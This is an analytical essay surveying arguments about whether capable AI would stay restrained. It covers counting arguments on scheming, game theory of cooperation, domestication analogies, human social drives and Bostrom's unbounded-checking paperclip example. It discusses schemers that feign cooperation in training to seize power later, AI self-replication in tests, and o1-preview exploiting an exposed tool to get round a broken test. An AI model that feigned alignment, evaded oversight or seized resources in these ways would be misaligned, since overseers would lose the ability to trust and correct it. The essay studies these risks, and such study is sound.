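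Rarity is harder to judge, because "rare" has no fixed meaning in an infinite collection. In the usual order, one whole number in ten is a multiple of ten. But the whole numbers can also be listed as 10, 1, 20, 2, 30, 3 and so on, alternating multiples of ten with the other numbers. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but about half of any long stretch now consists of multiples of ten. Saying what share of an infinite set has some property therefore requires a measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to its members.

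Choosing a measure that looks neutral doesn't settle the matter. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three reasonable methods give different answers:

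- Choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the third of the circle opposite, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It must fall within a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

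The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the selection process. In the comments, one reader objects that almost any measure will make minds that value human happiness rare, unless somebody deliberately builds that value into the measure. The post's writer replies that this is another counting argument, about measures instead of minds, and compares it to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it wasn't very hard for a selection process to make legs common.

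The reader's objection is reasonable, since a measure that ignores human concerns would be unlikely to favour them by luck, but the engineers who train AI systems are not ignoring those concerns. Nearly all the possible arrangements of ten thousand bricks are heaps, yet bricklayers nearly always produce walls. A commenter called stcredzero raised this point when MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, granting that possible AIs may be practically boundless but asking about the ones that a near-term human civilisation could practically invent.

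A measure can also express ignorance, as long as it isn't taken to describe how people train AI. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what it would mean for an agent's final goals to be "randomly generated". He represents the goals as a score for each possible outcome. Swapping the scores of any two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, so that no outcome is favored in advance, and the measure can't rule out any range of scores entirely. On these assumptions he finds some truth in the claim that agents have reason to seek power, though an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

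Under Tarsney's conditions, being ignorant of an agent's goals means treating every listed outcome as equally likely to be its favourite, so the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the list has a hundred outcomes, each has one chance in a hundred. If the same futures are grouped into three broad outcomes, each has one chance in three. An outcome in which the AI leaves people alone could appear on either list, so its probability could be one in a hundred or one in three. Tarsney treats the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as a separate premise and says he is unsure whether it will prove hard.

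### The dispute over counting arguments

People have argued most about the choice of measure in the case of schemers, AIs that behave as their trainers want during training in order to gain power later, for goals of their own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out what he calls the counting argument. An AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as a real wish to do the task. A schemer can do equally well with almost any long-term goal, whether paperclips, staples or happiness, because it behaves well only as a means to that goal. More kinds of schemer can therefore succeed in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

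Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this version, which he calls strict. He compares it to predicting where a man named Bob will eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants matters little, and someone who doesn't know his taste might do better to divide their probability evenly among cuisines than among restaurants. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

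In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope (2024) reply to the counting argument with a parody. They apply the same reasoning to a neural network, the kind of trainable program behind modern AI, that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on 992 pairs. The number of ways to fill in answers for every pair while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways give wrong answers to almost all the other pairs. By the counting argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but in practice it learns to add.

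Tom Goldstein and colleagues report that they produced bad networks by rewarding failure on problems outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect in training but no better than chance on new problems, and their internal settings were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one example, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new problems, where guessing would get 50%. Training therefore doesn't draw at random from everything that fits the data.

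Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour one. It works for the sides of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each side equally often. It fails for all the orientations a die could come to rest in, since dice hardly ever stop on a corner. They also reject Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

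The parody refutes a simple count of everything that fits the training data. It is a weaker objection to counting the descriptions that produce each result, as several commenters on the essay argued. Suppose a network's settings take up 30 bits. A simple rule that needs only 10 of them leaves 20 bits free, so 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, settings carry out that rule. A complicated rule that needs 25 bits leaves five free, so only 32 settings carry it out. A random draw would pick the simple rule 32,768 times as often. Adding is much simpler than a long table of arbitrary answers, so counting this way implies that networks should learn to add, not that learning is impossible.

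One sceptical reader wondered what the counting still added to the argument in that case. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, most guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess near 60% is still a very good one. The same reader cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded a video-game program for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the program learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds was enough to fix this, although countless other wrong goals would also have fitted the new rounds.

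One defender's reply, the most telling, is that an AI able to plan and deceive can perform well in training whatever its goals, which the coin program could not do. A network that has only memorised its sums fails as soon as someone gives it new ones, and its makers can discard it, but a competent deceiver would get the new ones right too. Networks' usual success at generalising is therefore much stronger evidence about visible failures than about hidden ones, and Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% seems lower than that evidence supports.

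That leaves open whether training produces pretence more easily than the real thing. Carlsmith suspects pretence is harder, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking whether to stop. In a rough calculation, he estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity, so having a simpler goal frees very little capacity for a schemer. The extra reasoning might use a thousandth of its computation, a thousand times as large a share. He warns that the calculation may not apply to models with memory, or to ones that can do more of their processing in repeated passes. The commenter who raised the point about pretence accepted that the extra computation needed to deceive is some evidence against scheming, but thought it might be infinitesimal.

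SE Gyges, a more recent critic, takes the dispute beyond scheming. *Counting Arguments and AI* compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that proteins couldn't have arisen naturally because so few of the possible ones work. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing them at random. The human proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Gyges thinks AI developers search in a similar way, starting from systems they already have and from data that people produced, so the question is which minds they can reach from there.

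Gyges also claims that a count of this kind has always been the core of Yudkowsky's case for doom. Some passages support this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, and in their 2025 book he and Soares call it vanishingly unlikely that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, "no matter how it was trained". But he had conceded in 2016 that the size of the space isn't enough to complete the argument, and instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a random draw. Gyges's conclusion is also limited, because knowing that developers start from somewhere in particular doesn't show whether the minds nearby are restrained. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still cause a disaster.

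### A thousand minds

An example shows how much the answer depends on the probability assigned to each possible mind. Suppose there are 1,000 possible minds and 10 of them are restrained. If people are equally likely to build any of them, the probability of restraint is 1%.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible minds are restrained, and that training keeps only the minds that act cooperatively. All 10 restrained minds pass. Of the 990 others, 99 also pass, because they are able and willing to pretend. If the 109 remaining minds are equally likely, the probability of restraint is 10/109, or about 9%. Training has removed nine-tenths of the unrestrained minds, but a restrained mind is still unlikely because the 99 pretenders pass every test the trainers set.

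Finally, suppose that training also favours real restraint over pretence by ten to one, perhaps because pretending takes extra reasoning. Each restrained mind then counts ten times as much as each pretender, and the probability is 100/199, or about 50%. If training instead favoured pretenders by ten to one, the probability would drop back to its starting value of 1%.

| What training does | Weight of restrained minds | Weight of unrestrained minds | Probability of restraint |
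|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any mind with equal chance | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Keeps only minds that act cooperatively | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| Also favours real restraint ten to one | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Favours pretence ten to one instead | 10 | 990 | 1% |

Every row has the same 1,000 minds, 10 of them restrained, so the odds of restraint start at 1 to 99. Each useful effect of training multiplies the first number by ten, giving 10 to 99 and then 100 to 99. Carlsmith's calculation about the disadvantage of pretending is an attempt to estimate the second multiplier. The tests that developers run provide evidence mostly about the first.

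The initial count matters too. If 100 of the 1,000 minds were restrained, and one in ten of the other 900 could pretend, cooperative behaviour alone would raise the probability of restraint to 100/190, or about 53%. A pessimist who starts with a low figure and an optimist who starts with a high one could therefore agree about what training does and still disagree about the result. The right starting figure depends partly on whether the existence of kind humans counts as evidence.

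A pessimistic commenter on the May 2026 post reasons in much the same way, using numbers only as illustrations. In this example, a superintelligent network with random settings would have a vanishingly small chance of being friendly, pre-training on human text would raise that chance to something like 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. On these figures, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on training, and the enormous number of possible unfriendly minds has little effect on it.

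### What the size of the space supports

The size of the space still matters. Restraint is one fairly particular arrangement out of a great many, so someone who expects a capable AI to be restrained needs to explain what would bring it about. "I can't see why it would want more" doesn't explain this, because it describes the speaker's imagination. An explanation would identify something in the way people make the system that favours restrained minds over the others. As the example of the 1,000 minds shows, a process that favours cooperative *behaviour* is only part of the explanation. There must also be a reason for the process to favour minds that are really cooperative over minds that find cooperation useful for now.

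Boudry's comparison with domestication and Heylighen's claim that training selects for usefulness both try to explain what would make an AI restrained. The size of the space of possible minds is not enough to refute them. Whether they succeed depends on what training rewards and how hard it is for an AI to fake the rewarded behavior. Pessimists who expect an AI to seek power must also explain what would cause it to do so. Their explanation, instrumental convergence, has to meet the same standard, and Tarsney's results suggest that it does so better in some situations than in others.

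Gyges's comparison with creationism also suggests that an optimist about AI needs to name a process that produces restraint the way natural selection produces working proteins. Biologists could answer the calculations about proteins because they knew that natural selection keeps the variants that work and builds on them. If they had known of no such process, the calculations would have been a fair reason for doubt.

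## Where human cooperation and modesty come from

Biologists understand fairly well how people became cooperative, but less well how they became modest. The counter-charge relies on this work for its premise that human restraint grew out of particular circumstances that an AI much stronger than people would not share. If restraint instead tended to appear wherever minds have to deal with one another, optimists could expect it from a machine without imagining themselves in its place.

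### Relatives, favours and coalitions

The simplest case is cooperation between close relatives, who share many genes and so meet the condition that made restraint so unlikely among the foxes much more easily. *Evolution of Cooperation* sets out the biologist William Hamilton's form of this condition, in which selection favours help when r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of the two animals and c and b are again the cost and the benefit. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so selection favours giving up the equivalent of one offspring if a brother or sister gains more than two. A first cousin, with an r of 0.125, would have to gain more than eight. Sterile worker ants are an extreme example, since they help the queen, who passes on the genes they share, instead of having young themselves.

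An AI has no relatives among humans. Copies of one model would be as alike as identical twins, so if the rule applied to them at all, it would favour loyalty among the copies.

According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, most studies of who cooperates with whom find that kinship matters, but that cooperation also extends well beyond kin. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explained how cooperation between non-relatives could evolve. A hunter with more meat than he can eat loses little by feeding a neighbour who caught nothing, and the neighbour gains a great deal. If the neighbour does the same when their luck reverses, both are better off than if neither had shared.

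The arrangement is open to cheats, who eat the meat and later offer none. Trivers argued that many familiar feelings evolved to deal with this problem. Gratitude prompts people to repay a favour, guilt prompts them to make up for a missed one, and moral anger discourages cheating. He gave the same explanation for some kinds of dishonesty and hypocrisy, and he thought every person had both altruistic and cheating tendencies. On this account, natural selection made people good at exchanges in which kindness usually benefits the person who shows it.

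Human modesty seems to come partly from social pressure. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that many hunter-gatherer bands have no chiefs because people like being in charge but hate being bossed about, so the rest of the band combines against anyone who starts giving orders. They begin with gossip and mockery, move on to disobedience and expulsion, and occasionally kill the offender. The !Kung of the Kalahari told another anthropologist, Richard Lee, that they routinely belittled a young man's kill so that he would not come to think of himself as a chief. Boehm relied largely on accounts of recent foragers, so it is uncertain how far back such customs go.

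Each of these sources of restraint depends on different conditions, few of which would hold between people and a much stronger AI.

| Source of restraint | What it requires | Between people and a much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Shared genes, and a benefit large enough to justify the cost | Missing |
| Reciprocity | Repeated meetings, memory of past conduct, and something each side wants from the other | People may have little to offer |
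| Reputation | Others who hear about bad conduct and can refuse to deal with the offender | Works while the AI needs the good opinion of others |
| Coalitions against dominators | Members who can communicate and are stronger together than any one of them | Fails if the AI is stronger than everyone combined |

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory shows more exactly why the power to punish matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

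Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the players keep meeting and each follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. The discount factor, δ, is how much a player values a point in the next round relative to a point now. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. A low δ can represent impatience or a real chance that the players will never meet again.

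A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). If T is the temptation to defect (5), R the reward for cooperating (3) and P the punishment after cooperation breaks down (1), cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. When δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so cooperation fails. At 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so gaining 2 points now cancels out losing 2 points in every later round.

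Now suppose one player is much stronger and would still earn 3 points a round after cooperation ended, because it can make or take whatever the other used to provide. For that player P is 3, and the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1. Any player who discounts the future at all has a δ below 1, so the stronger one defects however patient it is, because it loses nothing in later rounds. Smaller advantages raise the threshold less. A player who would earn 2 points after a breakdown needs a δ of at least about 0.67 to keep cooperating, and one who would earn 2.5 needs at least 0.8.

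Reputation has the same weakness. *Dynamic utility*, a paper on the mechanisms of reciprocity, gives R ≥ (1 − q)T + qP as a condition for cooperation to hold, where q is the probability of knowing another player's reputation. With the original points, a cheat gets 5 from partners who don't know its reputation and 1 from those who do, so at least half the partners have to know. If the cheat still gets 3 from partners who know, all of them have to know.

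The weaker player's one remaining option is to accept worse terms. Suppose the two keep cooperating but split the 6 points so that the stronger gets 4 and the weaker 2. The stronger player's threshold falls back to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = 0.5, and the weaker player's is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so two patient players can still cooperate. Inequality therefore doesn't rule out cooperation as long as the stronger side gains something from it, but the weaker side has to give up part of an equal share.

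Experiments with people also suggest that inequality does not always hurt. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, studied groups whose members could pay into a shared fund. Inequality could increase the group's total payoff when the fund's returns rose in proportion to contributions, but reduced it when the fund paid out only above a threshold. In a similar threshold game, described in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, differences in how much players had to spend harmed cooperation more than differences in how productive their contributions were. Whether the richer player had twice or three times as much made little difference. Some players may have thought it fair to give equal amounts, and others to give equal shares of what they had. The richer players in that game still needed the others, or at least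 did better when the group reached its target, whereas pessimists worry about a player who would do just as well alone.

### Whether AIs would learn to cooperate with one another

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that the conditions for cooperation could arise among machines. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he considered a future in which a great many AIs compete and none dominates. He argued that this competition might not strip away every value that doesn't help its owner win, as is usually feared, because harsh competition also produced human beings and their values. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so competition tends to create cooperation and ways of protecting it. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy helps to prevent anyone from getting so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Since many other animals show something like affection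 and play, and cooperation has evolved many times independently, he suggested that a society of AIs might develop similar values.

He did not claim that this would happen everywhere. His conditions include roughly equal power, gains from trade, a need to guard against cheats, and memory and reputation. A less obvious condition is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" because they can't work out the consequences of every possible theft, and the rule gives the right answer often enough. An AI that could do the calculation each time would not need the rule.

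AIs might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember every past dealing, and might be able to read one another's internal workings, which would make deception very hard. Other conditions look harder for them to meet. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have much less to trade than two people with many interests each. Some AIs may also be far stronger than others, although Millidge points out that an AI stronger than any other can still be weaker than all the others combined. If strength added up, four equally strong AIs could hold back one that was three times as strong as each of them, much as the bands Boehm describes hold back a would-be chief.

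Another part of the talk weakens this comparison. Millidge said the ancient Egyptians never built a world empire because a pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself, and then officials, who might keep the taxes. Human rulers depend on helpers who have their own ambitions and can desert. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, so it would need fewer allies and its opponents would have fewer people to win over.

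Several commenters on the talk doubted that cooperation among AIs would do much for humans. One noted that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our record with other species is not encouraging. Another compared a society of AIs to a world of companies, which can have reputations and keep agreements but which nobody values for their own sake. Someone, apparently Millidge, agreed in a reply that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans". In the talk, Millidge had suggested making as many AIs as possible friendly, so that they would band together against the rest, and linking human brains more directly to machines. Both are attempts to keep humans among those whose interests count.

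Millidge weakens the idea that cooperation is a purely human accident. But he makes restraint plausible only between AIs of comparable strength, and the repeated game gives little reason to expect the strong to show restraint toward someone they don't need.

### Behaving well when there is a choice

Even cooperation that included people might not last. A player who follows grim trigger with a discount factor δ of 0.9 can cooperate for a thousand rounds, then defect as soon as doing so would no longer leave it worse off. Similarly, two shop assistants may both leave the till alone while a camera is running, and nobody will know which of them is honest until the camera breaks. In both cases, good behavior shows only restraint by someone who had no good opportunity to do otherwise.

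A commenter on Millidge's talk described three reasons someone might treat a friend well. They might care about the friend for the friend's own sake, they might work out each time that being friendly benefits them, or they might have worked this out long ago and been friendly out of habit ever since. The habit can look a lot like caring, but the commenter argues that it is fragile, because people drop habits all the time once they stop being useful. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped almost immediately when this no longer made sense. On this view, someone who is friendly out of habit differs from someone who calculates only in taking a little longer to betray a friend.

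The feelings Trivers described are mostly forms of caring. People evolved to feel gratitude because returning favours tended to benefit those who did it. But a grateful person isn't calculating that benefit, and may leave a generous tip in a town they will never visit again. It is harder to say how reliably people are kind to those who could never retaliate.

There is good evidence that human restraint evolved because people dealt repeatedly with near-equals. The counter-charge depends only on this evolutionary claim, not on the stronger claim that a person's restraint disappears whenever those circumstances do, which is false of many people. An AI without that history would need another source of motive for restraint, and optimists have proposed some candidates.

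### Selection by breeders

One candidate is selection by developers, which Boudry compares to domestication. He and Friederich developed the comparison in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expected competition to make them selfish. He also argued that the conditions under which altruism evolves, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would probably not hold for AIs that outclassed people.

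Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. They distinguish domesticated from feral populations by who controls reproduction. If humans decide which individuals breed, the population is domesticated. If the animals escape and choose their own mates, it has gone feral. House cats are in between, since most find their own mates. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated.

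In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control.

If the comparison with breeding is sound, restraint doesn't require repeated encounters between near-equals, because a breeder can reward it. Machines might even turn out tamer than animals, because they have no wild ancestors. In the essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that cattle and pigs still kick and struggle after thousands of years of domestication, because breeding has only partly overwritten the instincts of their wild ancestors. He thinks developers should aim for machines without even a hint of a self-preservation instinct.

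Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication can produce dangerous AI. An army could select AI systems for lethality, and they would count as domesticated, as fighting dogs do. They also think that competition between companies need not favour dangerous products, since passengers wanted safe aircraft and air travel became much safer. But air crashes are public and airlines pay for them, whereas an AI that behaved well only while it had to would satisfy its customers until it began to misbehave.

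That possibility is the main difficulty for the comparison, because a dog can't work out which traits its breeder wants and fake them. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfishness. They answer that only an AI that was already selfish would want to do this, so the argument may be circular. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, who claims that selection *produces* selfishness. It works less well against the schemers Carlsmith describes, which need only some goal that their trainers would have removed, even one as harmless-sounding as counting grains of sand. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper and say they have not ruled out other disasters involving deception.

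Müller and colleagues object in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI systems will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that this is probably true "and not without risk", but that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also denies that language models deceive in the full sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes do better when the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such benefit from fooling people, because doing so doesn't affect whether anyone copies it.

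Boudry's last point shows that language models probably have not evolved to deceive as moths have, provided that nobody selects among them for the results of deception. An AI with a goal might still find deception useful, and Boudry and the pessimists mainly disagree about whether AI systems have goals in any relevant sense. The dog breeders' success is not very reassuring either, because they could safely judge dogs by behaviour only while someone could put down a dog that turned out badly. Boehm's account has a similar condition, since the people who object to a bully must be able to do something about it. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so. If AI systems ever did this freely, people would lose the control over reproduction on which the comparison with breeding depends.

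### Copying human social drives

Another way to give a machine human restraint would be to find out what produces it in people and build something similar. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, explores this idea for a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, guided by built-in rewards. Byrnes, who also wrote the article mentioned earlier on why the pessimists' arguments seem alien to human intuitions, expects that by default such an AI would pursue its rewards with callous indifference to people. But he thinks human drives are worth studying because humans sometimes end up kind.

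Byrnes concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works similarly when the friend is thinking about you, and makes people want others to like and admire them. People also have a spiteful version of each for their enemies, which Byrnes would leave out of an AI. Either drive could go badly wrong in a very powerful AI. One with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and keep them blissful on heroin, and one that only craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes thinks that in humans, approval also develops into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as an honest one, and that this holds people back from ruthlessly pursuing other aims.

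As with the shop camera, the question is whether that pride would survive in an AI with nobody to fear. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time, and he sets out his doubts as a dialogue. His pessimist argues that Byrnes himself stays honest because he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could tell lies that nobody could conceivably catch, so, on the pessimist's account, it would never imagine this. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power tend to behave badly.

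Byrnes's optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". The optimist also examines shame. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly cares if he annoys someone by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly fears falling short of his own idea of himself, and that a motive like this can withstand extreme differences in power, though only in certain setups and not automatically. One ruler and one man's introspection are thin evidence. At most they make it plausible that human restraint sometimes outlasts the threat of punishment, and they don't show how often it does.

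Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write such motives into a machine. Programmers would first need to locate the AI's concepts of human emotions, and he knows of no detailed model of those emotions. They would also have to ensure that the AI sympathized with the right things. People's sympathy responds to cues such as faces and voices, and they can feel it for a teddy bear but not for a stranger they despise. He also doubts that rewarding an AI with people's approval would teach it to be honest, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He tentatively suggests instead making the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in telling the truth. He admits the plan looks convoluted.

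## Whether a capable AI would be content with little

An AI that felt neither sympathy nor pride might still leave people alone if it wanted very little for itself. Boudry's idle machine seems harmless for this reason. Being content here means reaching a point where more resources would add nothing one wants. A reader who wants only Jane Austen's six finished novels is content once she has them, but one who wants as many books as possible never will be.

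People can also stop without reaching a limit. Suppose a woman enjoys each new book slightly less than the last, but always enjoys it a little. She will stop buying when the next book is no longer worth the trip to the shop, and from the outside she will look just like the Austen reader. But if the shop offers free delivery, she will start buying again and the Austen reader won't.

### Why people often stop

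People can eat only so much and wear one coat at a time. Work tires them. They expect to live for about eighty years, so a plan that takes two centuries to succeed is of little use to them. They also like doing things other than work, so a carpenter who could earn more by working on Saturdays may prefer to spend them with her children.

Only the limits on eating and dressing are limits on what people want. The rest, like the trip to the shop, make it harder to get more. The carpenter may well want the money, and would take it if she didn't have to give up her Saturdays. Many of these obstacles would be small for an AI that doesn't tire or age and can run many copies of itself at once. The contentment of people who face them is therefore poor evidence about what such an AI would do.

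Bostrom observes that people usually gather far more than they need to live, often for status, friends or influence. The pursuit of status has no natural limit, because the second-richest person in a country can try to become the richest, who then has to stay ahead. An ambition such as curing every disease has a limit, but it is far beyond what any individual could reach.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing people tell us much about whether a capable AI would be content with little. A friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but nobody has ever offered it to him. Yudkowsky accepts that some people really would do nothing with it, though he suspects that a couple of days of questioning would show that his friend cared about something beyond his own neighbourhood. He is right that untested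 contentment is weak evidence that the friend would refuse the universe, but it isn't evidence that he would accept it either.

### Ten paperclips

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine whose goal has a definite limit might still act without limit. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

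Say the machine is 99.9% sure that it has ten good paperclips. It can't be completely sure, because a sensor could be faulty or a memory false. If it inspects them again and replaces any bad ones, the probability rises to 99.99%, a gain of 0.09 percentage points. The inspection is worth something because the machine can still correct a mistake. If each further round also removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the gains look like this:

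| Round of checking | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 99.9999% | 0.0009 |

All the rounds together can never add more than 0.1 points. But if the machine cares only about the ten paperclips, doing nothing gains it zero, so another round is always better. If a bigger computer would make the next round more reliable, the machine has a reason to build one, and no reason to avoid building it on someone else's land.

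Bostrom's argument depends on the machine valuing no other action more than further checking. People rarely check endlessly because they have other things to do. Someone who has checked the oven twice goes to bed because they value sleep more than a third check. However, giving the machine more goals doesn't always help. If it wanted a designer suit, a handbag and a watch, it could acquire all three and then spend for ever checking that none was fake. It would stop only if the checking got in the way of something else it wanted, such as leaving the forests standing.

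Limiting an AI's goal to a small place may not limit the resources it seeks either. Bostrom considers a superintelligent agent that cares only about the region around its original home. It could still use resources from elsewhere to defend the region, or to build computers that work out how to use it better. He expects gathering those resources to take far less effort once a machine can build space probes that copy themselves. He also allows that an agent without such technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. That fits Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent could gain near-absolute power.

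### What could make the machine stop

One remedy is to penalize the machine for effort. Suppose each round of checking counts as much against it as losing 0.01 percentage points of probability. It will do the first round, which gains 0.09 points, and skip the second, which gains only 0.009. Even a penalty 10,000 times smaller would stop it after five rounds.

Training could probably make a model somewhat averse to effort, since running a model costs money and developers have a reason to reward quick answers. But developers also reward models for solving hard problems, and Yudkowsky argues that this teaches persistence. In his example, OpenAI tested whether its model o1-preview could break into a program and read a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model searched the network, found a management tool left exposed, and used it to start a new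 copy of the program that printed the text.

In this episode, the model worked hard toward a goal its testers had given it, and OpenAI reported that the test system stayed secure. The episode is not evidence that the model wanted anything more once it had the text. A system can persist at a task and still be content after finishing it, although one that is never quite sure it has finished might not become content.

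A machine that dislikes effort could also get something else to do the work. Yudkowsky points out that a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might find that creating them takes the least effort. Penalizing the machine for its effects on the world, including the effects of anything it builds, would rule this out. But making even one paperclip changes the world, so somebody has to decide which changes to penalize.

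A commenter on the reading guide thought it would be enough to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If the machine couldn't understand the restriction on harm and disturbance, the commenter argued, there would be no reason to think it could understand the request for paperclips. This is a good answer to the worry that the machine would misunderstand, but it doesn't show that the machine would care about the restriction. Training can teach a system to avoid damage that its trainers notice, such as deleted files. It is less likely to teach a general reluctance to change the world, because trainers can't penalise harms that they miss or that have never happened.

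The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk, but after delivering it, the machine could spend forever checking that it had. A ten-minute deadline would make checking pointless once the time was up, because the machine could no longer correct a failure. It could still do a great deal of harm before then, and a more capable machine could do more harm in the same ten minutes.

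A repeated deadline can also be a reason for restraint. A machine that has to make ten million paperclips every year could slightly reduce the chance of a miscount this year by seizing the planet and checking again, but people might resist and disrupt next year's production. After thousands of recounts, such disruption is surely more likely than a miscount. This reason for restraint weakens as the machine becomes better able to defeat people who resist.

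Training seems more likely to produce a deadline than the other limits, because reinforcement learning usually scores a system on tasks that end. A system might therefore learn to care only about its score on the current task. It might instead learn a longer-lasting goal that happens to earn good scores. Companies that hope to cure cancer with AI also have reason to want systems that pursue long projects. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers should mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own, and that the most important motives are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue.

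Another possible limit is to have the machine accept the first plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses his idea to describe AI agents. An agent with limited information, computing power and time can't compare every possible future, so it looks for an adequate plan. On this view, budgets, requests for human help and decisions to stop are all ways of using limited resources to pursue a goal.

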